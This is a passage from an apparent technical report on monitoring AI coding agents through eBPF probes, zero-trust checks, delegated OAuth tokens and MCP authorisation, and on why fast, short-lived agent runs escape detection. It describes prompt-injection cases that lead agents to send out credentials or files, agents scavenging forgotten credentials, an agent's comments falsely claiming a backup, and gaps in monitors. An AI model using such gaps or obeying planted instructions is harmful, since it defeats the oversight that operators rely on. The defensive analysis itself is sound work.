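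Reading model traffic has more requirements than recording actions. According to AgentSight's current documentation, eunomia-bpf's *agentsight 1.0.29*, eBPF capture needs Linux and administrator rights. On Windows and macOS, AgentSight uses session files that the agents write themselves, so it loses the independence from the agent that the method was meant to provide.

The probes must also find the TLS library. Claude Code and programs based on Node.js carry their own copy inside the program file, so a probe on the system's library misses their traffic. AgentSight now searches the program file for the TLS functions. It can't read the traffic of Cursor, an AI code editor, through eBPF, partly because Cursor's messages are in a format that AgentSight doesn't interpret. An update to any agent could unintentionally make its traffic unreadable to the probes too. The process and file events would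 continue, so if an agent takes many actions but shows no model traffic, a company should treat that as a sign that the probes have failed.

Storage is another weak point. By default, AgentSight saves a recorded session in the folder where the user started it. For a coding agent, that is usually the project folder, where the agent can change files. Sending the records to a separate server, as with Sysmon's events, would reduce the risk of tampering.

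An instruction planted in a tool result becomes part of the trace that the second model reads, so it could mislead that model as well as the first. Zheng and colleagues didn't test for this. Their attack case shows that a second model can recognise a planted instruction, but that instruction wasn't written with a second model in mind.

### The privacy cost of recording prompts

eunomia-bpf, the community that maintains AgentSight, advises users to treat its records as sensitive, since they can contain prompts, replies, file paths, message headers and network destinations. Like a proxy's log of decrypted traffic, they may expose source code, customer records and the provider's API key, as well as any personal questions that the developer typed.

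A proxy's privacy exemptions don't apply to probes on the TLS library. If a company leaves connections to health and banking sites encrypted at the proxy, the probes may still copy the content, because they read it before encryption and don't use the proxy's exemption list. The company would have to build the same exemptions into the sensor. Limiting the probes to known agent programs, as AgentSight does, at least excludes employees' browsers.

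Sending the trace to a second model for analysis can mean sending it to another company. A developer who agreed to use one provider's agent may not expect their employer to share the conversation with a different provider. The employer can avoid this by running the second model on its own servers, but that model may be weaker.

Companies can also do without the prompts. In experiments by King and colleagues, using kernel events alone instead of both records lowered XGBoost's AUROC from 0.99 to 0.93 for familiar kinds of attack and from 0.85 to 0.75 for unfamiliar kinds. Companies might sensibly keep kernel events routinely, store encrypted prompts for a few days, and let reviewers open them only after an alert. Without the prompts, reviewers could still establish that the agent sent the file but would have little evidence of why.

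## What does zero-trust authentication control, and what does it miss?

An encrypted connection ends at the service a program is calling, and the service decrypts the request. If a company controls that service, or the service accepts the company's rules, the company can have each request checked and logged on arrival, without a substitute certificate or monitoring software on the laptop. Zero trust requires this check at every service, whereas companies used to rely on a firewall around the office network and let programs inside it reach most systems.

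### From Google's network to a US standard

BeyondCorp's *A New Approach to Enterprise Security* dates Google's version of zero trust to Operation Aurora, a 2009 attack that led Google to rethink how employees and devices reach its internal applications. Ward and Beyer (2014), in *BeyondCorp*, explain that under the older design, attackers who get through the firewall have fairly easy access to everything behind it. Google therefore stopped treating its internal network as privileged and moved its company applications onto the internet, behind an access check.

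*Zero Trust Architecture* (Rose, Borchert and colleagues), finalized in August 2020 as NIST Special Publication 800-207, defines zero trust as a set of ideas for making "accurate, least privilege per-request access decisions" on a network that attackers may already have entered. Least privilege means granting only the permissions that a task needs. The idea is older than the document, which mentions that the Jericho Forum argued in 2004 against trusting a request because of its network location. The document credits the name to John Kindervag, then at the research firm Forrester.

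### How a request becomes a decision

Rose and colleagues separate the component that decides from the one that enforces. A request for a company service goes through these steps:

1. A program sends its request to an enforcement point, often a gateway in front of the service.
2. The enforcement point forwards the request to a decision point.
3. The decision point checks the identity of the user or program and the state of the device, such as missing security updates. It compares them with company policy, and may also consider the time, the location and the account's earlier behaviour.
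4. It grants or denies access and logs the decision.
5. The enforcement point opens the connection or refuses it. If the decision point later withdraws its approval, the enforcement point ends the connection.

*BeyondCorp Part III* (Cittadini, Spear et al., 2016) describes Google's enforcement point, a proxy in front of the company's internal web services. The proxy terminates the TLS connection, checks the user's login and the device's certificate, applies the rules and forwards the request over another encrypted connection. Like the proxies in front of many public websites, it can read requests without an extra root certificate on the laptop.

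For each request, Google's proxy logs the user, the device, the response code, some of the headers and the details needed to reconstruct the access decision. As with an interception proxy, the agent normally can't reach the log. But the log doesn't contain the whole request, so the service also has to record what the user read or changed.

The proxy applies broad rules, such as one that bars low-trust devices from submitting source code. Each service still makes finer decisions, such as whether a given user may change a given item. A company can change the central rules quickly. When plugins shipped with its Chrome browser had a flaw, Google wrote a rule that sent users of outdated versions to an update page, and the rule was in force across the company within 30 minutes. A company could presumably block a faulty version of an agent in the same way if requests identify the agent.

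Zero-trust checks on the user and device often don't distinguish a coding agent from the developer running it. On laptops, Google keeps the device's private key in the operating system's certificate store so that command-line tools can also present the device's certificate. Coding agents work largely through command-line tools, so on such a laptop an agent's commands could arrive with the developer's login and the laptop's certificate, pass both checks and appear in the log as the developer's own.

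A session that opened before the agent read a planted instruction may still be open afterwards. SP 800-207 defines zero trust in terms of per-request decisions, but its list of principles allows access to be granted per session, based on a check made "sometime recently". A company can require another check during the session, for instance when the agent requests a new resource or behaves unusually, though this makes access somewhat slower and less convenient.

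### Identities for software

A service can tell an agent from its user only if the agent has its own identity, but many agents use their user's credentials instead. NIST's *Back to the Future*, a blog post on agent identity, describes this as a common pattern and criticizes it for leaving nobody clearly accountable for an action.

Another quick solution is an API key, a string that a service issues to a program. The key doesn't prove who is using it, since anyone who copies it can make the same calls. It also tends to give access to the whole service and may stay valid for years. NIST points out that keys are often stored unprotected in configuration files and logs, the kind of files a coding agent reads as it works.

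A client certificate gives better proof of a program's identity, because the program never sends its private key to the service. But somebody has to get the certificate to the right program and replace it before it expires. Companies with thousands of programs that start and stop all day need to automate this.

SPIFFE (Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone) is an open standard for doing so. Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, include it among the standards that companies could use to identify agents. SPIRE, the software that implements SPIFFE, issues an identity as follows:

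1. An administrator registers a name for a program, along with properties that identify the program, such as its container image or the account it runs under.
2. A helper process on each machine proves the machine's identity to a central server.
3. The program asks the helper for an identity. The helper finds out from the operating system which process is asking and compares its properties with the registered ones.
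4. If they match, the program receives a private key and a certificate with the registered name. The certificate lasts an hour by default, and the helper renews it before it expires.

SPIRE identifies a program by what it is and where it runs, so the program doesn't need a stored password. This works well for an agent in a company's data centre, but less well for a coding agent on a laptop, where the agent and its shells run under the developer's account and may have much the same properties as the developer's other programs. Two copies of one agent also get the same name unless the company registers them separately, so the certificate alone might not show which copy acted, or for whom.

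Short-lived credentials limit the damage from theft, because someone who copies a ten-minute token has at most ten minutes to use it. NIST warns that some operators give short-lived agents credentials that outlast them. DPoP ties the token to a private key that the program uses to sign each request, so a copied token is useless without the key. Neither measure stops an agent from misusing its own valid token, which it can do within seconds.

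### One delegated request, field by field

A certificate can identify the agent, but the code host must also identify the user the agent is working for. OAuth, the standard behind most screens where a user approves one application's access to another, does this with access tokens. An authorisation server issues a token after the user approves, and the application presents it to the service instead of the user's password.

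The IETF's token exchange standard for OAuth (RFC 8693, from 2020) defines a token that identifies both a user and the program acting for them. The subject field holds the user, and the actor field holds the program. The standard calls this delegation. If the token identifies only the user, the standard calls it impersonation, because the service can't distinguish the program from the user.

In the 90-second run, the agent fetches recent code changes with the developer's own token. Suppose the company has instead linked the code host to its own authorisation server. At second 40, the agent program sends that server proof of the developer's login and of its own identity, and gets a delegated token in return. The table compares plausible contents of the two tokens. A personal token is often just a random string, so the code host looks up the equivalent details in its own records.

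| Field | Delegated token | Developer's own token |
|---|---|---|
| Issuer (iss) | The company's authorisation server | The code host |
| Subject (sub) | The developer | The developer |
| Actor (act) | The coding agent, with a number for this run | None |
| Audience (aud) | The code host | The code host |
| Scope (scope) | Read one project | Read and write all the developer's projects |
| Expiry (exp) | Ten minutes after issue | 90 days after issue |
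| Key (cnf) | The agent's public key | None |

When the delegated request arrives, the code host verifies the issuer's signature and confirms that the token is meant for the code host and hasn't expired. It then uses the key to check the agent's signature on the request, and checks whether the scope allows the request. Its log can record that the agent read the project on the developer's behalf, and a reviewer can use the run number to find the right session.

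If the agent uses the developer's own token, the code host returns the same code, but its log shows that the developer read the project. The token also gives the agent far more authority than it needs, because the agent can write to every project from the start. An agent with the delegated token would have to obtain a new one with write permission to save the fix at the end of the run.

If the agent passes the fetch to a subagent, the token's actor field can also contain the earlier actor, which preserves the chain of delegation. RFC 8693 treats earlier actors as information only, so the service decides access based on the user and the current actor.

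The delegated token improves the record only if the agent uses it. Developers often keep a personal token on their laptops, and a version-control tool may use it automatically. NIST also warns that an agent under strict limits may find forgotten credentials and use them to gain more access. A company that introduces delegated tokens therefore has to remove the old credentials, which is probably more work than introducing the new tokens.

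### Authorisation in the Model Context Protocol

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) has its own rules for access to remote tool servers. Its *Authorization* (2026) is part of the final July revision, although it builds on OAuth 2.1, which is still an IETF draft. When a client calls a protected server without a token, the server refuses the request and points the client to its authorisation requirements. The server should also list the scopes, or permissions, that the request needs. The client opens the user's browser, the user approves access, and the authorisation server issues a token, which the client must include in every request.

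Each token is for one server. The client must state which server it wants the token for. A server must reject tokens meant for other servers, and it must not pass the client's token on to a service behind it. Without these rules, the operator of a harmless documentation server could reuse an agent's token to access the company's customer database. However, the protection depends on the authorisation server supporting it, according to the security considerations published with the revision (Model Context Protocol, 2026).

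An agent can start with few permissions and request more as it works. If its token lacks a permission, the server should identify the missing one, and a client that acts for a user should request a new token. The client requests its earlier permissions along with the new ones so that it doesn't lose access it still needs. As a result, the token tends to accumulate permissions over a long task, which works against least privilege.

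According to the release announcement for the Model Context Protocol (2026), a gateway can now authorise a call using the operation and tool names in its headers. A gateway could therefore let an agent use a search tool but not a deletion tool. The tool's arguments are in the message body, so a decision based only on the headers can't account for what the agent searches for or which project it changes.

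The rules leave two large gaps. Authorisation is optional in MCP, and local servers that the client launches as subprocesses should not follow these rules. Those servers instead take credentials from the environment they start in, and on a laptop these are often the developer's own.

In *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28*, written for the Agentic AI Foundation, Tabata (2026) finds no fundamentally new authorisation concepts in the July changes. This makes them easier for companies to adopt, because many existing identity systems already work this way. Tabata also notes that agents may keep working long after the user first interacts with them, and considers refresh tokens, which a client exchanges for new access tokens, particularly important for such work. A refresh token in effect gives its holder long-lived access, so the holder needs to protect it as carefully as any long-lived credential.

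### What is final and what is still a draft

NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE) is planning a project on the identity of agents inside companies. The paper by Booth and colleagues is a draft concept for the project, and NIST took comments on it from February to April 2026. Much of the paper consists of questions, such as whether an agent's identity should last only for one task, how to bind it to a human's identity, and how an agent could prove its authority for a specific action. The project's first phase leaves out agents from untrusted outside sources.

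The paper received over 600 formal responses, according to the announcement of a November talk by Galluzzo, *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (2026). The project's page, NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, still invites comments and lists a draft project description as a later step. (SI stands for "Super Intelligence", which the page now uses in place of AI.) The project has not yet produced finished guidance.

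| Work | What it offers for agents | Status |
|---|---|---|
| NIST SP 800-207 | The general zero-trust design | Final, 2020 |
| OAuth token exchange | A token with both user and agent | Final, 2020 |
| Rich Authorization Requests | Permissions more detailed than a scope | Final, 2023 |
| MCP authorisation | Tokens for remote tool servers | Final, July 2026, but optional |
| OAuth 2.1 | The version of OAuth that MCP builds on | Draft |
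| Identity assertion grant | Access to other applications based on the user's company login | In development |
| Transaction Tokens | Permissions that narrow as one program calls another | In development |
| WIMSE | Workload identity across several systems | In development |
| NIST IR 8587 | Protection of tokens against theft and forgery | Draft |
| NIST concept paper on agent identity | Questions and candidate standards | Draft |

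A company can therefore build the delegated request to the code host from finished standards, if the code host supports them. The unfinished work mostly concerns longer chains, in which one agent calls another or a task crosses several companies' systems. The identity assertion grant would also let a company's login system approve an agent's access centrally, so users wouldn't have to approve each application themselves.

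### When an authorised action is wrong

Even a perfect identity check establishes only who is making a request. An agent that has read a planted instruction still has the same certificate and token. Valenzuela, in *The Agent Identity Problem*, points out that the identity, device and source address can all pass inspection while the agent pursues someone else's purpose. In his example, an agent is asked to summarise a supplier's contract, and a hidden passage tells it to collect any credentials it has and send them to a web address. The agent complies, and the user receives an ordinary summary.

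Security researchers have long called this the confused deputy problem, in which a program with legitimate authority uses it on behalf of someone who has none. Rose and colleagues warned in 2020 that an attacker might trick a software agent that manages a company's security into acting on the attacker's behalf. They also note that someone with valid credentials can still use whatever access those credentials grant. In their survey of attacks on agents, Dehghantanha and Homayoun assume that an agent may follow any malicious instruction that reaches its model, and they list tokens that grant overly broad access as a typical precondition for attacks through cloud services.

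The obvious remedy is to issue narrower tokens, and a company can go further by having an enforcement point allow or block each action. If the library the agent downloads in the 90-second run contains a planted instruction, the effect of each control depends on what the attacker wants the agent to do.

| Planted instruction | Developer's own token | Delegated token for one project | Rule for each action |
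|---|---|---|---|
| Copy another of the developer's projects | Allowed | Refused | Refused |
| Send a project file to an unfamiliar host | Not checked | Not checked | Refused, if the rule lists permitted hosts |
| Add a hidden flaw to the fix | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |

The delegated token helps by confining the agent to one project. But the developer asked the agent to change that project, and the permission this requires also allows harmful changes. Somebody would have to examine the change itself, such as a colleague who reviews the code before the company uses it.

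Valenzuela's version of the rule for each action puts an enforcement point between the agent and its tools. Before deploying the agent, the company lists what it may do, and the enforcement point checks every action against that list. The agent in the contract example may read documents, draft replies and return summaries, so the enforcement point would block an attempt to send credentials to an outside address, whatever the agent had read. This is sensible, but Valenzuela gives no measurements of how well it works, and the example is easy because the agent's job is so narrow.

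Such a list is much harder to write for a coding agent. In the 90-second run, the agent learns that it needs a newer version of a library only after it runs the tests. The list would have had to allow the agent to install any package from the registry, including harmful ones, or the agent would have stopped after 14 seconds. Booth and colleagues ask how to establish least privilege for an agent whose actions nobody can fully predict at deployment, and there seems to be no settled answer.

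The enforcement point could ask the developer about each action instead. At five seconds per answer, the 24 tool calls would take two minutes to approve, longer than the run itself. NIST warns that frequent requests teach people to click "allow" without reading, and compares the effect to attacks that bombard a user with login prompts until they accept one. It mentions approved "flight plans" as a possible way to ask fewer questions. If the developer approves a plan before the agent reads any outside text, an instruction planted in that text can't influence the plan. But the plan would have to let the agent adapt to what it learns along the way, so the agent might still be able to follow a planted instruction without departing from the plan.

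Unusual behaviour may reveal a misled agent. Rose and colleagues expect a decision point that considers past behaviour to notice when an account departs from its normal pattern of access. Valenzuela recommends the same for agents, but also writes that they have neither a person's daily rhythm nor a service account's fixed routine, so their normal behaviour may be difficult to define.

He also suggests planting honey tokens, which are fake credentials that no legitimate task requires, and treats any contact with one as unambiguous evidence that something is wrong. That is too strong for a coding agent, which might read a honey token during an ordinary folder search. An attempt to log in with the credential would be much stronger evidence.

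### Microsegmentation

Microsegmentation divides a network into small zones with an enforcement point at the edge of each, so that an attacker who takes over one machine can't easily reach the others. Rose and colleagues list it as one way to build a zero-trust network. It can also limit what an agent can reach. NIST suggests running local agents in a tightly controlled container, and the company could allow that container to connect only to the model provider, the package registry and the code host.

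This restriction would block the upload to the unfamiliar host without anyone having to decrypt it or work out its purpose. It would also block any documentation site that nobody had thought to add. Because it depends only on the destination, it would let the agent send anything to the three permitted services.

### Services outside the company's policy

Zero trust mainly controls which people and programs can use a company's own resources. In the 90-second run, the agent reads a file on the laptop, where the developer's account already has permission, and uploads it to a host the company doesn't own. None of the company's enforcement points handles that upload unless the company also checks outgoing requests. If the host requires a login, its owner applies separate rules and keeps the log private.

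The model provider and the package registry are also outside the company's control. The provider can read every prompt, but the company gets only the records that the provider shares. A public registry usually lets anyone download a library without logging in, so it has no identity to check. The code host may not support the company's delegated tokens, and if the developer uses a personal account there, the company's authorisation server isn't involved.

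Rose and colleagues accept that an organisation can't impose its internal policies on outsiders. They also expect companies to keep logging and analysing network traffic under zero trust, using addresses and other metadata for the traffic they can't read, which may be most of it.

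## Why do fast, short-lived agent calls escape detection?

Security companies often say that agents escape detection because they work at "machine speed". Valenzuela uses the phrase both for how agents call services and for how quickly companies should enforce policy on them. The phrase covers four separate problems, which weaken different controls.

| Problem | What goes wrong | Controls it hurts most |
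|---|---|---|
| Sampling | The agent starts and finishes between two checks | Periodic scans and inventories |
| Delay | The alert arrives after the action | EDR alerts, cloud logs, human review |
| Attribution | Nobody can tie the records to one run | Proxy logs, network logs, access logs |
| Missing baselines | Nobody knows what is normal for this agent | Anomaly detection, on the endpoint or in a zero-trust decision |

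### Sampling

A periodic scanner detects a program only if the program is running at the moment of a scan. Suppose the scanner looks every T seconds and a run lasts d seconds, with d shorter than T. A scan catches the run only if the run starts in the last d seconds before that scan. If the start time is random, the probability is

P = d / T.

For hourly scans, T is 3,600 seconds, so the 90-second run has a 2.5 percent chance of detection and a five-second agent has a 0.14 percent chance. More frequent scans help, but individual actions can be very short. In the logs that Zhu and colleagues gathered, the median request took 38 seconds and the median tool call took 0.3 seconds.

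| What the scan has to catch | Hourly scan | Scan every minute | Scan every second |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 90-second run | 2.5% | 100% | 100% |
| A median request (38 seconds) | 1.1% | 64% | 100% |
| A five-second agent | 0.14% | 8.3% | 100% |
| The two-second upload | 0.06% | 3.3% | 100% |
| A median tool call (0.3 seconds) | 0.01% | 0.5% | 30% |

A scan every minute would always find the agent in the example, but it would coincide with the upload in only one run out of 30. Both figures are upper limits, because the scanner still has to recognise what it finds.

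Scans are more likely to catch an agent that runs repeatedly. If each run lasts d seconds and a scan happens every T seconds, the chance of detecting at least one of n runs at random times is 1 − (1 − d/T)ⁿ. An hourly scan therefore has a better than even chance of finding an agent that has done 28 runs of 90 seconds. Products like Claude Code are easier to detect because people leave them open. Zhu and colleagues found that waiting for the human made up 92 percent of all session time, and that a tenth of sessions lasted about six hours or more. Hourly scans are a reasonable way to find out who uses agents, but they are almost useless for finding out what happened in one run. They are weakest against an agent that a server starts in a container for one task and then deletes.

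### Continuous recording and its volume

A continuous sensor writes an event whenever a process starts, however briefly the process runs, so d/T no longer matters. The company then has to move, store and search all those events.

Sysdig, which sells security monitoring, reports that about seven processes appear at the kernel level for every action an agent logs, according to Help Net Security's *Sysdig AI Defense puts runtime guardrails on AI agents*. At that ratio, the 24 tool calls in the example would produce about 170 process records in 90 seconds, not counting records of files and connections.

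Sysdig calls this an "early insight" and doesn't say how many agents it studied or what it counted as an action. There is little independent evidence for the number. *AgentCgroup* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a study of 144 coding tasks run in containers, also describes each tool call starting its own processes but gives no count. King and colleagues found that the median session in their containers started seven programs in total. The ratio must depend heavily on the work, since a test suite can start dozens of processes and a file read may start none. Seven is plausible for some agents, but there is no good reason to treat it as a constant.

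The cost of storage is a more general problem. *Agent-Native Telemetry* (He and Yu, 2026) reports that large companies routinely produce tens to hundreds of terabytes of logs a day, and cites studies in which 80 to 90 percent of the log data was repeated boilerplate. At the prices it quotes, up to 50 cents a gigabyte to take logs in, a company that produces 10 terabytes a day would pay up to $5,000 a day. A single search through one day of those logs would cost another $50. He and Yu propose a more compact format, so they have some reason to stress the waste, but the prices are public.

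Process records from coding agents add little to log volume. Zhu and colleagues logged 432,510 tool calls by 43 developers over roughly eight months. If each call started seven processes and each process left a two-kilobyte record, the total would be about 6 gigabytes, which would cost $3 to ingest. Volume is therefore a weak reason not to record the processes that agents start, though it is a better reason not to record every file that every program opens.

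Companies usually cut the cost of continuous recording by filtering what they log, which can bring back the gaps that recording was meant to close. For example, CloudTrail logs API calls in a customer's account on AWS, Amazon's cloud platform. According to AWS's *Working with CloudTrail log files*, it delivers only the events that match the customer's settings, and customers can choose separately whether to log operations on stored data. If an account logs only administrative changes, an agent may read a thousand stored files without any of those reads being recorded.

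A missing record also doesn't prove that nothing happened. The sensor may have dropped it, or nobody may have been monitoring that part of the system. He and Yu propose numbering and signing the records so that a later reader can detect gaps, but they say this proves only that the collected records are complete. It can't reveal an event that no sensor was set up to observe.

### Delay

After an event, the sensor has to send it to a central service, the service has to match it against its rules, and a person or program has to respond to the alert. If these steps take L seconds in total, an agent that makes r calls a second completes rL more calls in the meantime.

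The agent in the example makes 12 model calls and 24 tool calls in 90 seconds, or 0.4 calls a second. During a 30-second delay, it can make 12 more calls, a third of the run's total. A human review that starts ten minutes after the run begins comes more than eight minutes after it ends.

Real agents are often slower. The average request in the logs from Zhu and colleagues works out at about 0.08 calls a second, so an agent would make only two or three calls during a 30-second delay. But nine out of ten requests finished within 6.4 minutes, so a review after ten minutes would come too late for most of them.

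Whether a delayed alert is useful also depends on what the agent does next. The upload takes two seconds, so an alert triggered by the upload can't save the file unless something acts on it within that time. With the same 30-second delay, an alert triggered by the library download at second 30 would arrive at second 60, ten seconds before the upload begins. But downloading a library is ordinary work, so a team could hardly stop the agent every time.

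### Measured detection times

AWS states that CloudTrail delivers logs an average of about five minutes after a call, but doesn't guarantee this. *How fast is CloudTrail today?* (Cox, 2023) measured the delay in the accounts of Tracebit, a security company. Logs took about two and a half minutes on average to reach storage, and 99 percent arrived within little more than five minutes. Fewer than 1 event in 3,000 took longer than ten minutes, but the slowest took over 16 hours. Cox did not measure CloudTrail's other delivery routes.

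After logs arrive, the monitoring system still has to process them before it can raise an alert. On a 2024 help page from Panther, which sells log monitoring, a customer reports about 15 minutes between an event and its alert, and the company replies that this delay is within reasonable limits.

Managed detection services, in which an outside team watches a company's sensors, report similar times. CrowdStrike's *Fastest Mean Time to Detect. Highest Detection Coverage. The Leader in MDR* reports that the company's mean time to detect was four minutes in a 2024 test by MITRE, a US non-profit. CrowdStrike says this was up to 11 times faster than competitors, which would put the slowest at about 44 minutes. The test covered only detection, so any response would have taken longer.

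None of these figures comes from a test with a coding agent, and some products have probably become faster since. Still, the shortest average is longer than the 90-second run.

CrowdStrike's 2026 report puts the average time between an attacker's entry and their move to another system at 29 minutes, with a fastest case of 27 seconds, according to TechRadar's *‘This is an AI arms race’*. These figures cover human attackers as well as agents. *Agentic adversaries cut attacker intrusion times to minutes* (Nicole, 2026) reports CrowdStrike's claim that agents complete whole intrusions in minutes and that it tracked 26 of these intrusions in 30 days. CrowdStrike sells fast detection and benefits from such numbers, but they are consistent with the calculation above. Detection that takes four minutes would come before the average attacker moves to another system, but well after the fastest one has.

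### The 31-second repair

Sysdig's other well-known figure comes from a ransomware attack, in which the attacker encrypted a victim's data and demanded payment. Sysdig attributes the attack to an AI agent. Clark (2026), in *JADEPUFFER*, gives the times of one sequence in which the agent repaired a failed login:

| Seconds after the failed login | What the agent did |
|---|---|
| 0 | Failed to log in to an account it had just created |
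| 12 | Tested two possible causes at once |
| 31 | Sent a corrected set of commands |
| 42 | Logged in |

Clark argues, reasonably, that a person would have needed much longer to read the error, find the cause and write the fix, though nobody timed a person for comparison. The Decoder's *JADEPUFFER is the first agentic ransomware operation* points out that no victim, police force or other security company has confirmed the account, and that Sysdig sells products for detecting such attacks. Expel's *The “first” fully agentic ransomware is here, but we aren’t panicking (yet)* (2026) objects that a human operator still directs the model.

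The attacker's speed is plausible. In the logs from Zhu and colleagues, the median model step took about five seconds, so an ordinary coding agent often reacts to an error faster than this attacker did. But the speed of one repair doesn't show how fast the whole attack ran. Clark counts more than 600 separate sets of commands without saying how long they took, so the report doesn't give a value for r.

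### Checking before the action, or pausing the agent

Some controls, such as interception proxies and zero-trust enforcement points, avoid both sampling and delayed detection because they check each action before it goes ahead. However, the agent has to wait for each check. If each one took a tenth of a second, the 24 tool calls would take 2.4 seconds longer in total, which few developers would notice. Codex already spends a median of 0.13 seconds per tool call on things other than running the tool, according to Zhu and colleagues.

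Another option is to pause the agent as soon as something looks wrong. Linux can put an agent and everything it starts into a control group, a set of processes that the system manages together. *AgentCgroup* describes two commands for such a group. One freezes every process in the group until somebody releases them, and the other ends them all, including any that start while the command is running.

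Freezing the agent would make a ten-minute review useful again, since the agent would make no calls during it. The developer may have to restart some steps because connections time out, but that is better than ending the agent and losing its conversation. A freeze can't stop work that the agent has already handed to other machines.

Something still has to trigger the freeze quickly. Zheng and colleagues, whose system controls memory, found that agents' memory use can jump by gigabytes and fall back within one or two seconds. Ordinary monitoring programs react too slowly for that, so the system uses eBPF to enforce limits in the kernel, where it can react within microseconds. A simple security rule, such as a list of permitted hosts, could work at the same speed, but judging the agent's purpose takes much longer, especially if a second language model has to do it.

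### Attribution

Even with complete and prompt records, a reviewer has to work out which of them belong to the same run. Most identifiers on a computer are temporary. The operating system reuses process numbers, the network gives a deleted container's address to a new container, and tokens expire. *Quine* (2026) describes an extreme case, a design in which an agent's unique identifier is its process number and its working memory disappears when it exits. Anyone who recorded only that number could later confuse the agent with an unrelated program.

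To rebuild one run, a reviewer has to join fields from several records:

| Record | Fields that help to identify the run | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Agent's session log | Session, tool call, command, time | The log disappears with the container |
| Endpoint sensor | Machine, process, parent process, start time | The system reuses the process number |
| Container platform | Container, image, host machine, start and end | The platform keeps no history of deleted containers |
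| Network or proxy log | Addresses, ports, time | A new container gets the same address |
| Authorisation server | User, agent, run number, token expiry | Several copies of the agent share one token |
| Code host's log | User, agent, project, time | The agent used the developer's own token |

Suppose a reviewer starts from the code host's log, and the agent used the delegated token with a run number in it:

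1. The code host's entry for second 40 names the developer, the agent and the run.
2. The authorisation server's record for that run identifies the machine that asked for the token.
3. The session log on that machine contains a tool call that fetched the recent changes.
4. The endpoint sensor recorded a process with the same command at about the same time.
5. That process opened a connection, and its address and port lead to the matching entry in the proxy's log.

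The fourth step is the weakest because an ordinary process record doesn't contain the agent's identifier for the tool call, so the reviewer has to match the record to the call by time and command text. This is easy with one agent. But with ten copies working at the example's pace on one server, the other nine make about five tool calls within a second of any given event, and many of those will be the same test command. A one-second difference between machines' clocks is enough to cause mistakes. He and Yu's format would help because its records can refer to the task that caused an event, if the program writing the record knows the task.

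Cloud logs often identify the account behind a call better than the agent run that made it. AWS says CloudTrail's log of operations on stored data can include the user, any role the user took on, and whether they logged in with a second factor. If ten copies of an agent take on the same role, those fields may be identical for all ten.

Delegation between agents also breaks up the record of what they did. *AgentCgroup* reports that calls to a subagent took 18 seconds on average, and *Agentic AI Workload Characteristics* measured nearly a minute for some. In either study, the main agent would log each of these as a single tool call, although the subagent may have run many commands in that time. Nguyen, Ndebugre and Arremsetty (2026), in *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems*, warn that when one agent's work triggers another's, no single view shows the whole chain of tool calls. They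 compiled their list of threats with help from generative AI and an expert reviewer and didn't measure how often this happens, but it follows fairly directly from each agent having its own log.

A credential can also remain valid after its task ends. The ten-minute token that the agent gets at second 40 still works for about nine minutes after the run, and the developer's 90-day token can work for nearly three months. If somebody misuses either token in that time, the service's log will attribute the activity to an agent that no longer exists or to the developer. The authorisation server could revoke the agent's token when the run ends, but it would need a notification, which an agent that crashes won't send.

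Revoking the right credentials also requires knowing which agents exist. Valenzuela cites a survey by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, in which only 21 percent of organisations kept a real-time inventory of their agents. He adds that teams can copy an agent in seconds, so a periodic audit will always be out of date.

### Missing baselines

Anomaly detection learns what is normal for an account or a machine and flags departures from it. A simple version records some quantity, such as the length of a run, and calculates its mean μ and standard deviation σ. It then raises an alert for any new value x that is too far from the mean:

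|x − μ| > 3σ.

According to AWS's *Delivery of Insights events*, CloudTrail logs an Insights event only when an account's API usage differs significantly from its typical usage.

A new agent has no typical usage for the detector to compare against. Every host it contacts is new, so the unfamiliar host in the example stands out no more than the package registry does. If the agent instead works under the developer's account, its first runs may look like an attack on that account. After a few weeks, the detector will have learned the developer's and agent's combined activity as normal, and may then miss unusual behaviour by either.

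More history doesn't fully solve this, because agents vary their steps. Zheng and colleagues ran one task three times with the same agent. The runs took 402, 222 and 259 seconds and produced entirely different solutions, using different strategies and changing different files. With a mean of 294 seconds and a standard deviation of 95, the rule above would accept any run between 9 seconds and nearly ten minutes. Three runs are far too few for a real baseline, but a company may have no more for a new task.

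Behaviour that would be strange for a person can also be normal for an agent. Zheng and colleagues found that the agent ran the same test command at least three times in a row in 85 percent of tasks with one model and 97 percent with another, with a longest streak of 56. The mix of actions also changes during a run. Most file reading happens in the first third, and most shell commands come later. A detector that compares the most recent ten seconds with the start of the run would therefore flag a change that happens in nearly every run.

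Daily use varies just as widely. In the logs from Zhu and colleagues, 1 request in 100 needed more than 113 tool calls. A threshold of 113 would miss the constructed run, which made only 24 calls. It would also have flagged about 390 of the roughly 39,000 logged requests, most or all of them presumably legitimate. The logs also cover 23 models, so a baseline may describe a model that the agent no longer uses.

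The baselines Valenzuela recommends would cover the volume and timing of requests, their destinations and the order of API calls. They seem worthwhile for an agent with one narrow job, such as summarising contracts, because its behaviour should soon settle into a pattern. For coding agents, pooling the history of all agents of the same kind probably makes more sense, so that a new copy starts with a baseline. A list of permitted hosts needs no history, so it would flag the unfamiliar host on the first day.

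### Fuller logs and faster responses

Agents leave unusually full logs, which helps anyone investigating them afterwards. A developer who types 24 commands leaves little evidence of why, whereas an agent's session log also contains the request and the results that came before each command. Even in the attack described in Sysdig's report, the agent filled its commands with comments explaining what it was doing and which databases to delete first. Clark considers this a new opportunity for detection.

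Such comments show what the model produced, but they can be wrong about what happened. The same attacker claimed in its comments to have backed up the victim's data before deleting it, but Clark found no evidence of a backup. In the company's announcement, Sysdig's chief technology officer calls an agent's account useful context but not evidence. He proposes treating any mismatch between that account and the agent's recorded actions as a detection itself, which is a good idea where the records are complete enough to compare.

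Automated responses can also work as fast as an agent. Sysdig says its product can allow an action, block it or hold it for approval before it completes, and Help Net Security reports that a company's policies start in a mode that only raises alerts. The announcement gives no error rates, which matter because an agent makes so many calls. If a check wrongly blocked 1 percent of tool calls, independently of one another, it would interrupt about 21 percent of runs with 24 calls.

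Holding actions for approval makes the agent wait for a person again, and some systems carry out the action if nobody answers in time. Nguyen and colleagues recommend refusing the action in that case. A company could limit interruptions by holding only actions it can't undo, such as an upload to a host that isn't on its list. In the 90-second run, that rule would hold one of the 24 tool calls, and the developer could take as long as they needed to decide.

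## How were agents that exceeded their limits in 2026 discovered?

In July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed that their AI agents had broken into other companies' systems during security tests. Their accounts and one victim's report give enough detail to work out how long each incident went unnoticed and what revealed it.

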